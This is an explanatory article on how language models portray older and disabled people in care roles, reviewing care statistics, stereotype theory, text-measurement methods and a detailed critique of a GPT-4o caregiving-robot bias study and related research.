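# Stereotyped Portrayal of Older Adults and Disabled People in Language-Model Descriptions of Care Roles

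## Care roles, stereotypes and how generated text is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a large body of human writing. People use these models to write stories, character sketches and patient notes, and to get advice on looking after a parent. Much of this text contains care roles. Caregivers include paid care workers, such as nurses and home care aides, and family caregivers, who provide unpaid care, usually to a relative or friend. The person they look after is the care recipient. Since 2023, researchers have studied how models portray older and disabled people in these roles, and whether the portrayals show ageism (prejudice or stereotyping based on age) or ableism (prejudice or stereotyping that treats disabled people as lesser or less capable).

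Stereotyping can be hard to spot in a single text because the wording is often kind. The following two invented descriptions of the same woman illustrate this.

> Ruth, 79, has severe arthritis and uses a wheelchair. An aide comes at seven, the hour Ruth picked, to help her wash and dress. Ruth has taught the aide how to move her bad shoulder. By nine Ruth is on the phone about the tenants' association accounts, which she keeps.

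> Ruth, 79, suffers from severe arthritis and depends on a wheelchair. Every morning a devoted aide washes and dresses her. Ruth is a sweet soul who never complains, and her face lights up when the aide walks in.

Ruth has the same illness, chair and help in both descriptions. In the one where she keeps the accounts, she also picks the hour and teaches the aide her job. In the one with the devoted aide, she does almost nothing except suffer, depend on others and not complain, and her face lights up much as a toddler's might. That description isn't hostile, and quite possibly nothing in it is false, but it gives no sign that Ruth has an opinion about her own morning.

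### Need and stereotype

"Ruth needs help to wash and dress" is an accurate statement of need. It describes one person, somebody could check it, and an aide can act on it. Stereotyping begins when a writer draws conclusions that the need does not support, such as that Ruth cannot handle money or that somebody else should choose her bedtime. Making decisions for her based on such assumptions is paternalism, and writing about her as if she were a child is infantilization.

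A stereotype can also appear across many texts without being visible in any one of them. If a model writes a thousand stories and nearly every eighty-year-old in them is frail, the pattern is misleading, even though each story could be true.

Many disabled thinkers would object to the underlying assumption that a person who needs help is therefore dependent. In *What is Independent Living*, the disability-rights campaigner Adolf Ratzka (2003) described independent living as a philosophy and a movement of disabled people who work for self-determination. He wrote that it means having the same choices and control in everyday life that nondisabled people have, not doing everything alone or needing nobody. In a Barcelona speech, Ratzka (2007) asked whether most people treat disability as a synonym for dependence, and offered his own life since contracting polio in 1961 as a counterexample. On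 this view, the Ruth who picks the hour and instructs the aide is independent even though she cannot dress herself, and more so than an able-bodied man whose family decides what he eats and when he goes out.

The hard cases involve people who can no longer give instructions, for example late in dementia. Their choices may be limited to small things, such as music or a seat by the window, and those around them have to infer their preferences from their habits and expressions. A description of their care can still include these choices.

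Bixby, Mirin and Caldwell (2026) note in *Caregivers with Disabilities* that the word "care" can imply a one-way, paternalistic relationship, and that many disabled people want support to live independently rather than someone to take care of them. Others have reclaimed the word to describe the ways disabled people look after one another.

### How many people need care, and how many give it

Researchers need to know how many older people need help before they can judge whether a model portrays too many of them as needing it. The Health Survey for England's *Social care for older adults* provides the best recent English figures, from 2024 interviews with people aged 65 and over in private households. Interviewers asked about 13 activities, from washing and using the toilet to shopping and paying bills. Two thirds (66%) needed no help with any of them. That share fell with age, from 75% among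 people aged 65 to 69 to 49% among those aged 80 and over, so a slim majority of the oldest group reported needing help with at least one activity.

In these figures, "need" includes people who manage by themselves but with difficulty. Far fewer people received help. In the month before the interview, 13% had received help with a basic activity such as washing or dressing, and 19% with a household one such as shopping. 24% had a basic need for which they got no help, so unmet basic needs were more common than help with basic activities.

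Age also predicts the need for help less well than readers of stories might assume. The Health Survey for England found that, after adjusting for age, 19% of older people in the least deprived areas needed help with basic activities, compared with 50% in the most deprived. Among older people with a long-standing illness that limited what they could do, 55% needed such help, so a large minority did not.

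Across the UK, too, many disabled pensioners do not receive care every week. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Family Resources Survey* (2026) reports that 45% of pensioners were disabled in 2024–25, but even among people aged 85 and over, only 26% received care every week. Both surveys leave out care homes, where need is far more common, so the true shares for all older people are somewhat higher.

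These base rates apply only to prompts that mention an older person without implying a need for help. A prompt for a story about a care-home resident already establishes that the character needs help, so researchers can only examine how the story portrays that need and whether the resident has any say in what happens.

Older and disabled people also provide a good deal of the care. Using survey data from 2021 to 2023, Bixby and colleagues estimate that 36% of adult family caregivers in the United States are disabled. Disabled adults were more likely than nondisabled adults to be family caregivers (24% against 19%), and disabled caregivers were more likely to provide at least 40 hours of care a week (26% against 19%). The National Alliance for Caregiving's *Caregiving in the US 2025* gives a much lower figure of nearly one in five, or about 12 million of 63 million caregivers.

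The two surveys define caregiving differently, which may account for some of the gap. Bixby and colleagues used data on regular care in the past 30 days, while the Alliance's screening question covers the past 12 months. Bixby and colleagues also count people as disabled if they answer yes to at least one of six questions, including one on serious difficulty concentrating or remembering. It seems safest to treat the American share as between a fifth and a bit over a third.

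British figures fall within that range. In the 2021 census, 28% of unpaid caregivers in England and Wales were disabled, compared with 18% of everyone else, according to Carers UK's *Facts about carers* (2025).

Many caregivers are also older adults. Kilmer, Omura and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Health Indicators Among Caregivers*, found that 35.4% of family caregivers in 35 US states and Puerto Rico were 60 or older in 2021–2022, up from 28.0% six years earlier. In the UK, about 1.33 million of the 5.8 million caregivers in census data are 65 or over, according to Carers UK. Age UK's *1.6 million older carers worry whether they’ll be able to keep caring* (2025) puts the number at 2.1 million, based on a household panel survey, and reports that 55% of them have a long-term illness or disability themselves. The census may undercount caregivers because its 2021 question in England and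 Wales no longer mentioned family members, friends or neighbours, which Carers UK thinks led some people to misunderstand it.

Among men in England, those aged 85 to 89 are the most likely to provide 50 or more hours of care a week, and 7.4% of them do. One older caregiver told Age UK about running a household for a 94-year-old mother with dementia and another with an 86-year-old husband who has heart failure. A model that portrays older and disabled people only as recipients of care leaves out these caregivers. Bixby and colleagues similarly criticize public discussion of caregiving for rarely treating disabled people as providers of care.

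### Why kindness and low expectations go together

The stereotype content model is social psychology's standard account of descriptions like the one with the devoted aide. It sorts stereotypes by warmth (whether people think a group means well) and competence (whether they think it can act on its intentions). According to Hong and Choi's (2025) summary in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, people envy groups they see as competent but cold, and disparage groups they see as neither warm nor competent. They most favour groups they see as both. They pity groups they see as warm but not very competent, and assume that these groups need looking after. Studies using the model place older adults in this last category, and researchers have also applied the two scales to disability.

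A group that competes with nobody poses no threat, so others tend to credit it with good intentions. If the group also has low status, they tend to attribute that to a lack of ability. People seen as harmless and unable to help their situation are usually pitied, and pity brings a wish to help but also a presumption that the helper knows best. When the stereotype concerns age, this attitude is benevolent ageism, which is kindly meant but assumes weakness or need.

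Some psychologists divide warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. This finer division is useful for studying care roles because a writer can call an old man wise and resilient, which credits him with ability, but never show him asserting himself. Calling him sweet does not make up for this, since the theory treats sweetness as half of the stereotype. Hong and Choi used a program to score generated personality descriptions for warmth and competence.

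### Tools for measuring text

In a counterfactual comparison, a researcher gives a model two inputs that differ only in one personal attribute and compares the outputs. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, built over 450,000 such prompts by inserting nearly 600 descriptors, including "Deaf", into 26 sentence templates. The title comes from a reply by BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that Meta has long since replaced. When a user mentioned being a woman who was hard of hearing, the chatbot replied that it was sorry to hear that, and that she could surely still enjoy hiking. When a user mentioned being a left-handed grandmother, it made small talk about summer walks. Smith and colleagues sorted the replies into 217 conversational styles and found that, in the larger version of the chatbot, sympathetic styles contributed most to the differences between descriptors.

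Smith and colleagues count any difference between groups as bias and leave it to researchers to decide which differences are benign. In care, some differences are plainly right. If advice on preventing falls stayed identical when the person's age changed from 30 to 85, it would be bad advice. Models also vary their answers to an unchanged prompt, so one pair of outputs proves little. Hong and Choi collected 100 answers for each age they tested. (The comparison also has a formal cousin, counterfactual fairness, which matters for care records.)

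The researcher still needs some way to compare the outputs. A sentiment score is a number that a program gives a text for how positive or negative its wording is. The simplest programs look up each word in a list and add the values. Suppose the list gives "severe" and "pain" −2 each, "sweet" and "cheerful" +2 each, and every other word zero. Then:

- "Ruth has severe pain on the stairs" scores −4.
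- "Ruth is a sweet, cheerful soul" scores +4.

The sentence that scored −4 is accurate, and it may help an aide keep Ruth from falling. The one that scored +4 expresses the pitying stereotype. More recent programs judge whole sentences, but they also learn from human writing, which presents pain as bad, so they can make the same error. A lower average score for texts about disabled people might reflect contempt, but it might just as well reflect mentions of impairments.

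Word counts measure content more directly. A researcher lists contrasting words, such as "decides" and "manages" against "frail" and "sweet", and counts how often each appears for a given length of text. Anyone can repeat the count, but it ignores context, as Hong and Choi acknowledge. For example, "Ruth is far from helpless" adds one to the count for "helpless".

Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are. A program first turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. For vectors *a* and *b* the similarity is

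$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

If we count only the words "choose" and "help", a text that contains "choose" four times and "help" three times has the vector (4, 3). Another text that contains "help" five times and never "choose" has the vector (0, 5). The top of the fraction is 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity is 0.6. A longer text with counts of (8, 6) would score exactly 1 against (4, 3), because the measure depends only on the proportions of the words.

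Hong and Choi used sentence embeddings instead of counts. An embedding is a vector, here of 1,024 numbers, that a language model produces so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. With embeddings, the similarity score can also fall below zero. Similarity is relevant to stereotypes because stereotyping portrays members of a group as alike. If a model's portraits of old people are nearly interchangeable and its portraits of young people are not, a researcher has reason to look closer, though the score alone doesn't show what the portraits have in common.

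Some researchers use a second language model to rate the texts, for instance by scoring from 1 to 5 how much control the care recipient has. This model can recognize that "far from helpless" doesn't mean helpless, and it can rate thousands of texts cheaply. But it was trained on much the same human writing as the model under study and may miss stereotypes that model reproduces, so its ratings are weak evidence until someone has checked a sample against human ratings.

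Close reading by people is the slowest method. Readers mark the passages that fit a set of written categories. If two readers do this separately, their rate of agreement gives some idea of how much the result depends on the reader. Close reading is also better than a word list for finding omissions, such as the tenants' association left out of Ruth's morning. The choice of readers matters because a nondisabled reader may well take "never complains" as a compliment. For their list of descriptors, Smith and colleagues brought in more than two dozen contributors, including experts in the language that disabled people prefer.

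### Two kinds of harm

Representational harm is harm that a text does to a group by how it describes them. Allocational harm occurs when a group gets less of some good, such as care hours or jobs. The description with the devoted aide may cause Ruth representational harm as soon as anyone reads it. She suffers allocational harm only if, say, an official reads it and gives her fewer hours of help as a result. Since all the tools above examine wording, evidence of allocational harm has to come from studying what people or programs decide once they have the text.

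## A caregiving robot described for 138 groups of people

In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) applied most of these tools to descriptions of a caregiving robot. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was the robot and varied only the person in its care. He concluded that GPT-4o described robots for older and disabled people in simpler and perhaps paternalistic terms, and robots for disabled people less positively. His figures are decent evidence that GPT-4o wrote differently for different groups, but weak evidence that it wrote worse for older or disabled people, partly because of how he grouped people.

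### One prompt and 138 labels

Korpan began every prompt with "You are a caregiving robot for a" followed by a label, such as "Bangladeshi person" or "person with dementia". He then asked for the robot's physical, behavioral, speech and interaction characteristics, its responsibilities, and a typical scenario. The answers had matching Characteristics, Responsibilities and Scenario sections, so he could analyze these separately as well as together. Some answers also had an introduction or a conclusion. He collected one more answer, using a prompt without a label, as a neutral baseline.

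Korpan sorted the labels into four categories and 20 subcategories, with 41 labels for age, 31 for disability, 25 for gender, sex and sexuality, and 41 for race, ethnicity and nationality. Some of the sorting is odd. "Healthy", for example, is a disability label. The gender category includes "straight", "cisgender", "man" and "woman" along with "trans" and "lesbian", so its average isn't a result about LGBTQ+ people, although the abstract presents it as one.

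The age category, which runs from "newborn" to "100 year old", matters most here. Only 12 of its 41 labels belong to the late-adult and old-adult subcategories, which start at 60. "Elderly" and "old", which Korpan put under general age, bring the total to 14. The other 27 labels describe babies, children, teenagers and adults under 60, so an average over all 41 mostly reflects people who are not old. Korpan gives no separate averages for the older groups.

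### The measures and the results

Korpan measured the length of each answer in words and its average number of words per sentence, which he called syntactic complexity. He also computed each answer's sentiment score and its cosine similarity to the unlabeled answer.

For that comparison he weighted the words by TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". With plain counts, words that appear everywhere would dominate the comparison, such as "the" and, in these texts, "robot". TF-IDF multiplies a word's count by a number that shrinks as more of the texts contain it. In the standard version, the weight of word *w* in text *d* is

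$$\text{weight}(w,d)=\text{count}(w,d)\times\ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where *N* is the number of texts and *n*<sub>w</sub> is the number that contain the word. Here *N* is 139 if there was one answer per label, plus the unlabeled one. Suppose an answer uses "robot" ten times and "medication" five times, and that all 139 answers contain "robot" but only 40 contain "medication". Then "robot" gets a weight of 10 × ln(139/139) = 0, and "medication" gets 5 × ln(139/40), or about 6.2. (Some software uses a variant that leaves common words a small weight.)

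These are the averages for the full answers:

| Category | Labels | Words | Words per sentence | Sentiment score | Similarity to unlabeled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | 750.02 | 16.68 | 0.153 | 0.257 |
| Disability | 31 | 732.06 | 16.75 | 0.125 | 0.215 |
| Gender, sex, sexuality | 25 | 715.20 | 18.63 | 0.145 | 0.196 |
| Race, ethnicity, nationality | 41 | 722.73 | 18.85 | 0.153 | 0.160 |

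Korpan tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce using analysis of variance, which compares the spread between group averages with the spread inside each group. He then used a second test to find which pairs of groups differed. Sentences were significantly shorter for age and disability labels than for the other two categories. Sentiment was significantly lower for disability than for age or for race, ethnicity and nationality. Answers for age labels were significantly closer to the unlabeled answer than those for any other category.

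### One answer per label

Korpan doesn't state how many answers he collected for each label, but his average word counts suggest it was very probably one. Every text has a whole number of words, so an average over 25 texts must be a multiple of 0.04, and 715.20 is. The other three averages also fit one text per label, since after rounding, 750.02 is 30,751 words divided by 41 texts, 732.06 is 22,694 by 31, and 722.73 is 29,632 by 41. If he had collected many answers per label, all four averages would fit this pattern by chance only about once in 77 times.

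The comparisons between whole categories can still be valid despite this, since each average pools at least 25 texts. But the texts are not fully independent, because some labels are nearly the same, such as "80 year old" and "octogenarian", or "dementia" and "alzheimers".

Claims about smaller groups are much less reliable. Korpan reports that GPT-4o wrote significantly fewer words about the robot's responsibilities for gender-identity labels than for adolescents, but this compares eight texts for gender-identity labels with two for adolescents ("15 year old" and "teenager"). Every measure of similarity to the baseline depends on a single unlabeled answer, which might have been quite different if generated again.

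He also ran many tests. Applying four measures to the full answer and its three main parts, for both categories and subcategories, would make 32 analyses. At his 5% threshold, one or two of those would look significant by chance alone. He gives no standard deviations or exact p-values, so readers can't tell which findings only just reached significance.

### Are short sentences paternalistic?

The sentences for age and disability labels are about two words shorter, a difference that Korpan suggests points to "a more generalized or paternalistic framing".

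Sentence length is a poor guide to whether a description is paternalistic. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) define ableist paternalism as well-meant treatment based on the mistaken belief that a disability is enough to show that someone needs help, rescue or guidance. It can include unwanted help, infantilization or dismissing the person's decisions. In their example, María, an older woman who has had a stroke and lives alone, refuses a nurse. Her worried son Matthew then offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, which she doesn't want either. The robot acts paternalistically if it alerts him without her consent.

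Two possible lines from a description of María's robot show the problem:

- "The robot tells Matthew whenever María has fallen."
- "The robot asks María before it tells Matthew."

Both are eight words long. Only one of them gives María a say.

A version of Korpan's argument limited to the robot's speech would be worth testing. People often use short, simplified sentences when they talk down to older adults, a habit gerontologists call elderspeak. If the robot spoke to an 85-year-old in shorter sentences than to a 35-year-old, that would be a warning sign. But Korpan's count covers the whole answer, without separating the robot's speech from the description around it.

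He also treats sentence length as a measure of detail, which leads him into a contradiction. In the Responsibilities part, GPT-4o wrote significantly more words for age labels than for labels in the gender or race category, and he takes this to mean that it described the robot's duties in more detail. But its sentences for age labels were also shorter in that part, which he takes to mean less detail. GPT-4o probably wrote more sentences for age labels and made them shorter. In the full answers, dividing average words by average sentence length gives about 45 sentences for an age label and 38 for a label in the race category. Someone would have to read the sentences to find out whether they contained more or less information.

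It isn't clear that older people account for the short sentences. The only age subcategory that Korpan singles out for short sentences is middle adulthood, from 40 to the late 50s. In the Responsibilities part, descriptions for this group had significantly shorter sentences than those for gender identity, sexual orientation, and race and ethnicity. Few people would read short sentences about middle-aged people as paternalism.

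### The lower sentiment for disability

The disability answers had an average score of 0.125, and the age answers averaged 0.153. Korpan doesn't name the program that produced these scores, but on the −1 to 1 scale that many such programs use, both averages are mildly positive and the gap is small. He connects the gap to a wider habit of presenting disability as a deficit.

The labels themselves could produce much of the gap. They include "depression", "anxiety", "eating disorder" and "traumatic brain injury". GPT-4o could hardly describe care for a person with depression without using the word "depression", which sentiment programs usually count as negative.

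One result fits Korpan's reading somewhat better. In the Characteristics part, where GPT-4o was supposed to describe the robot and not the person, the texts for disability labels scored lower than those for all three other categories. Symptoms should affect these scores less, though a line such as "speaks calmly to reduce anxiety" would still mention them. Korpan could have checked this by deleting the names of conditions and symptoms and rescoring the texts.

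### Whom the unlabeled robot looks after

Korpan argues that when he left the label out, GPT-4o defaulted to an older or disabled person as the one the robot helps, and that this default reinforces the assumption that care is mainly for them. Part of his evidence comes from K-means clustering, which sorts texts into groups by similarity. The program starts by placing a chosen number of center points among the texts. It assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns the number of groups requested, whether or not the texts naturally fall into that many. Korpan requested four, to match his four categories.

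He ran the clustering twice. Using TF-IDF weights, the unlabeled robot landed in a group with the older ages, cognitive and physical disabilities, and some nationalities. For the second run he used sentence embeddings. This time older adults, medical conditions and physical disabilities mostly formed a group of their own, and the unlabeled robot was outside it, among a mixture of ages, disabilities, gender identities and nationalities. So the unlabeled answer shared vocabulary with the answers for older people, but the resemblance did not hold up when he compared meanings. (The second run has a possible flaw too. Many programs of this type read only the first few hundred words of a text, and he doesn't say which version he used.)

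The similarity scores are also ambiguous. Answers for age labels were, on average, the most similar to the unlabeled answer, but infancy was the least similar subcategory. In the Responsibilities part, the answers for middle, late and old adults were all closer to the unlabeled answer than those for people with mental health conditions. On these figures, the default care recipient is an adult, who may or may not be old.

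TF-IDF may also exaggerate how unusual the answers for racial and ethnic groups were. A word that appears in only one of the 139 answers gets the largest possible weight, about 4.9 per use, four times the weight of "medication" in the example above. If GPT-4o repeated "Polynesian" in the answer for that label, the word alone would have made the answer look less similar to the unlabeled one, even if the two robots had the same duties.

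If the default robot was designed for an older or disabled adult, there would be good reasons for that. People rarely call looking after a healthy baby "caregiving", and adults who have caregivers are mostly older, ill or disabled. Robotics research has a similar focus. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) drew on nine reviews covering 8,016 studies and found that robots in care settings mainly served older people and children.

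The unlabeled prompt tests only whether a model assumes that someone who "needs a caregiver" is old or disabled, which is usually correct. It doesn't test whether the model assumes that someone who is "72 years old" is frail. That assumption is usually wrong, since most people aged 65 and over in the Health Survey for England needed no help.

Korpan's better objection is that the default treats care as medical and leaves out social, cultural and emotional needs. A robot that reminds an old man to take his pills but never asks about his friends would be a poor companion. But we can't tell from his similarity scores whether GPT-4o described such a robot, and he quotes none of its answers.

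He also compared the answers with the label words. Answers in every category were fairly similar to the disability labels, with averages from 0.197 to 0.284. All the answers were about care, and a label like "dementia" has an obvious connection to care that "late 30s" lacks. So although the age answers were more similar to the disability labels (0.242) than to the age labels (0.112), this doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o treats age as a disability.

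### What an unbiased answer would look like

The prompt "You are a caregiving robot for a deaf person" implies that the deaf person has a caregiver, though most deaf people don't need one. Neither do most Canadians, lesbians or 40-year-olds. For most of the labels, GPT-4o had to make up a need before it could describe the help.

This may explain why LGBTQ+ labels fell into the same group as mental health conditions and neurodivergence in the embedding analysis. Korpan worries that this grouping reinforces a stereotype of vulnerability, and it could. But a writer who has to explain why a lesbian needs a care robot will probably mention emotional support, regardless of the writer's views on lesbians.

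A newborn and an amputee need different things, so the answers should differ. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, points out that a difference between two test conditions does not by itself show harm. A claim of harm also needs an argument that the particular difference is bad.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, offer a way to do this. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. More than half were what they call correlation tests, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Such a test doesn't specify whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it ought to be, but they consider these tests useful for finding things to investigate. Korpan's prompt doesn't specify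 this either, and his results are probably best used in the same way.

Wang and colleagues built an alternative that uses questions with a stated right answer. Half of the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. In one, two men enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and somebody asks who could not understand the discussion. The model has to choose which guess would be the more harmful assumption. The right answer is the man in the wheelchair, because that guess matches a stereotype about disabled people.

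They then compute two scores. One is the share of the difference questions that the model gets right. The other is

$$\frac{\text{correct choices of a group}}{\text{correct choices of a group}+\text{groups singled out where both should be treated alike}}$$

A model that ignores all differences scores zero on the share of difference questions it gets right, while one that sees differences everywhere scores badly on the fraction. A version for care robots could ask whether the robot should announce itself when it enters the room, which matters more if the person is blind, and who decides when the person goes to bed, which blindness doesn't change.

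Newer models may err in the opposite direction from what Korpan feared. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the value-based questions from that test. They argue that models tend to default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Having each model decide whether group membership should matter before answering gave the best score on the difference questions in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. None of the sets was about care, but a model that defaults to equal treatment might design a robot for a blind person that communicates by nodding.

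Questions with right answers can't cover everything in a 700-word description. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) offers a good criterion for the rest. It analyzes 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives and proposes that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?". A person who needs help with nearly everything can still choose who gives it and on what terms, much as Ratzka argued about independent living. For the robot, this would mean checking whether the person sets its tasks, can refuse its help and can switch it off.

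The criterion has limits. A newborn decides very little, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care for someone with dementia may sometimes mean overriding a decision for safety. But the criterion would fit nearly all the adult labels.

Labels themselves also pose a problem. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customization, in which users set a robot's behavior themselves, from adaptation, in which the robot responds to its surroundings and often relies on assumptions about an "average" user. When a prompt says only "deaf person" or "octogenarian", the model has only an average to work from.

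The best answer might then be a robot that starts by asking people what help they want. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (2025) cites an earlier study of a robotic wellbeing coach, which recommended follow-up questions so that the robot would not act on stereotypes. Korpan's measures would not give credit for this, and would count the six-word question "What would you like help with?" as a simpler sentence.

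### Later studies

Nobody appears to have rerun Korpan's prompt on a newer model, or on GPT-4o with more answers per label. Other researchers have nonetheless cited his findings as settled. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, cite his results on simplified descriptions and lower sentiment without caveats. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, credits him with having shown "these biases empirically", but the biases it lists include treating close-knit families as unhealthy and assuming that everyone can afford respite care, neither of which he measured.

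The study closest to a follow-up is by Ng and Kasneci, who tested decisions instead of descriptions. Korpan had presented his own work as a complement to an audit of robot decisions, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024). Ng and Kasneci told four models, including GPT-4o, that they were robots with too little time or equipment to help everyone, and made them choose whom to help first. In one care scenario, a companion robot could comfort either a child or a grandparent, and whoever had to wait risked a night of distress. They collected 100 answers for each version of each prompt, 57,600 in all, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

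That sample is much stronger, but Ng and Kasneci asked a different question. They compared the models' choices with national differences in an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries tended to prefer sparing the young, though the strength of that preference varied by country. The models reproduced these differences poorly, especially in Chinese and Japanese. Even a model that matched them perfectly would usually put the grandparent second, so a good score would be little evidence that older people were treated fairly.

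Two other designs avoid specific weaknesses of the robot study. *ABLEIST* (2025), which examines generated hiring scenarios, scores infantilization as a separate category, so researchers don't have to infer it from sentence length. *AccessEval* (2025) pairs an ordinary question with a version that mentions a disability, such as "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" with and without "as a person with Speech Impairments". Neither version mentions a caregiver, so the model must have added any caregiver that appears in the answer.

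None of the 138 labels combines age with disability. This is the largest gap for older disabled people, and neither design would fill it. GPT-4o described a robot for an 80-year-old and another for a person with arthritis, but never one for someone like Ruth, who is old and has arthritis. Korpan lists such combinations as future work.

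## Disabled people in generated stories and social media posts

Korpan's prompt told GPT-4o that somebody needed a caregiver. Prompts in two 2026 studies asked for everyday stories and social media posts without mentioning care, and the studies' findings seem to disagree. Models portrayed disabled people as dependent and childlike in one study, but as proud, grateful and hardly ever miserable in the other.

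### Dependence in everyday stories

The dependent characters come from a study of intellectual disability, a condition that begins in childhood and limits both reasoning and everyday skills such as handling money. Special Olympics led the study with Oregon State University. In *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) had five models write about 25,000 short stories, half about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*, the models included ChatGPT and Claude, and the situations included crossing a street, playing a sport, going to a store and working at a job. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five models, then rated the stories.

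Special Olympics' press release *Is AI Fair?* (2026) reports the same pattern for all five models. Characters with intellectual disabilities more often needed extra care or were treated like children. They relied on others for help and decisions. They tended to be younger, even when the prompt gave no age, and were often presented as inspiring while doing ordinary things. The stories also showed more hesitation about including them, and some had a negative tone.

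The finding on supervision is the hardest to interpret. Difficulty with everyday skills is part of the diagnosis of intellectual disability, so an accurate set of stories would show people getting more help than usual. Special Olympics correctly objects that many people with intellectual disabilities live independently and make decisions without a caregiver, but it gives no base rate to compare the stories with.

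The findings on age and decision-making are clearer evidence of stereotyping. A diagnosis doesn't make a shopper younger, although people with intellectual disabilities die earlier on average, which could justify a small gap in age. A man who needs help crossing the street can still choose where he is going. Renee Manfredi, an athlete from Hawaii, made this distinction in her reaction to the study, which Special Olympics published: "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that."

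### "Over 100 times more likely"

According to the Special Olympics press release, stories about people with intellectual disabilities were "in some cases" over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone. The release doesn't include the two rates behind this ratio, and very different pairs of rates could produce it. In the invented examples below, one model has written 2,500 stories about each group.

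| Paternalistic stories, no stated diagnosis | Paternalistic stories, intellectual disability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.04%) | 100 (4%) | 100 |
| 5 (0.2%) | 500 (20%) | 100 |
| 20 (0.8%) | 2,000 (80%) | 100 |

If the rates were 0.2% and 20%, one in five stories about people with intellectual disabilities would contain paternalism, compared with four in five if the rates were 0.8% and 80%.

A very low base rate also makes the ratio sensitive to small errors. If the rater in the 20% example had overlooked five paternalistic stories in the comparison group, correcting the mistake would halve the ratio from 100 to 50, but the gap between the groups would shrink only from 19.8 to 19.6 percentage points. A base rate near zero is plausible here, since writers seldom have anyone take an adult who isn't described as disabled by the arm at a crossing. The phrase "in some cases" also suggests that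 the figure is among the largest of many comparisons, and with five models and several situations, one of them was likely to be very high.

The ratio could also be an odds ratio, which often appears in press releases as "times more likely". If 50% of one group's stories and 1% of the other's were paternalistic, the odds would be 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, for an odds ratio of 99. Paternalism would be only 50 times as common in the first group's stories.

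### The rater and the comparison group

Reading 25,000 stories by hand would take months, so it made sense to have a model rate them. But the rater, GPT-4-Turbo, had also written some of the stories. It may have treated its own habits as normal and scored them too low, which would shrink the gap between the groups. Its ratings may also have been affected by seeing the diagnosis, which would widen the gap. For example, if a woman waits at the curb while her brother crosses the road, the model may rate this as supervision if the story says he has an intellectual disability, but as keeping him company if it mentions no diagnosis. To measure this second error, researchers could delete the diagnosis from finished stories and have the model rate them again.

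Models can recognize ableism fairly well in text that contains it. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled people doing a job or a task. Disabled people and GPT-4o then separately marked and explained the ableist phrases. More than 100 other disabled people agreed equally with both sets of notes but preferred GPT-4o's, mainly for their consistency and accessible style. However, the researchers had regenerated each story until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in it. Because the sample included no stories without ableism, the study can't measure how often GPT-4o wrongly flags such stories. That error rate matters a great deal when the base rate of ableism may be 0.2%.

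An earlier comparison, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), was less favorable. Disabled participants appreciated that models caught common ableist remarks but found the explanations generic and judgmental and rejected some claims as presumptuous.

The comparison group causes a different problem. Writers tend to use the details they are given. If someone asks for a story about a left-handed woman, the writer will probably have her struggle with scissors, but nobody would conclude that the writer looks down on left-handed people. Some of the gap between the two halves of the 25,000 stories may likewise come from mentioning any condition at all. A better baseline would have included stories about people with asthma or a broken wrist as well as people with no diagnosis.

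The study also tested old models. OpenAI introduced GPT-4-Turbo in late 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what chatbots write at the end of 2026.

In a newer study of question answering, *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 500 questions in ten fields, with and without a disclosure such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." In their main example, a user asked about screen-reader settings and then requested a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price stock options. The model gave no equations, compared options to an insurance policy and offered to keep things "at this conceptual level". Human raters preferred the answers written without a disclosure in 82.4% of trials.

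Their main index is less convincing because it counts lost equations and technical terms but not added ones, so two ordinary answers to the same question would also score above zero. Reading level, which can move in either direction, fell by slightly less than one school grade. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, but only with prompts that had produced large effects in the open models. Newer models' answers can therefore still be condescending to disabled users, but how often is unknown.

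### The inspiration stereotype

Writers can also belittle disabled people by presenting them as inspiring for doing ordinary things or for staying cheerful while doing them. Many activists call stories that use this inspiration stereotype "inspiration porn", because their purpose is to make nondisabled people feel better.

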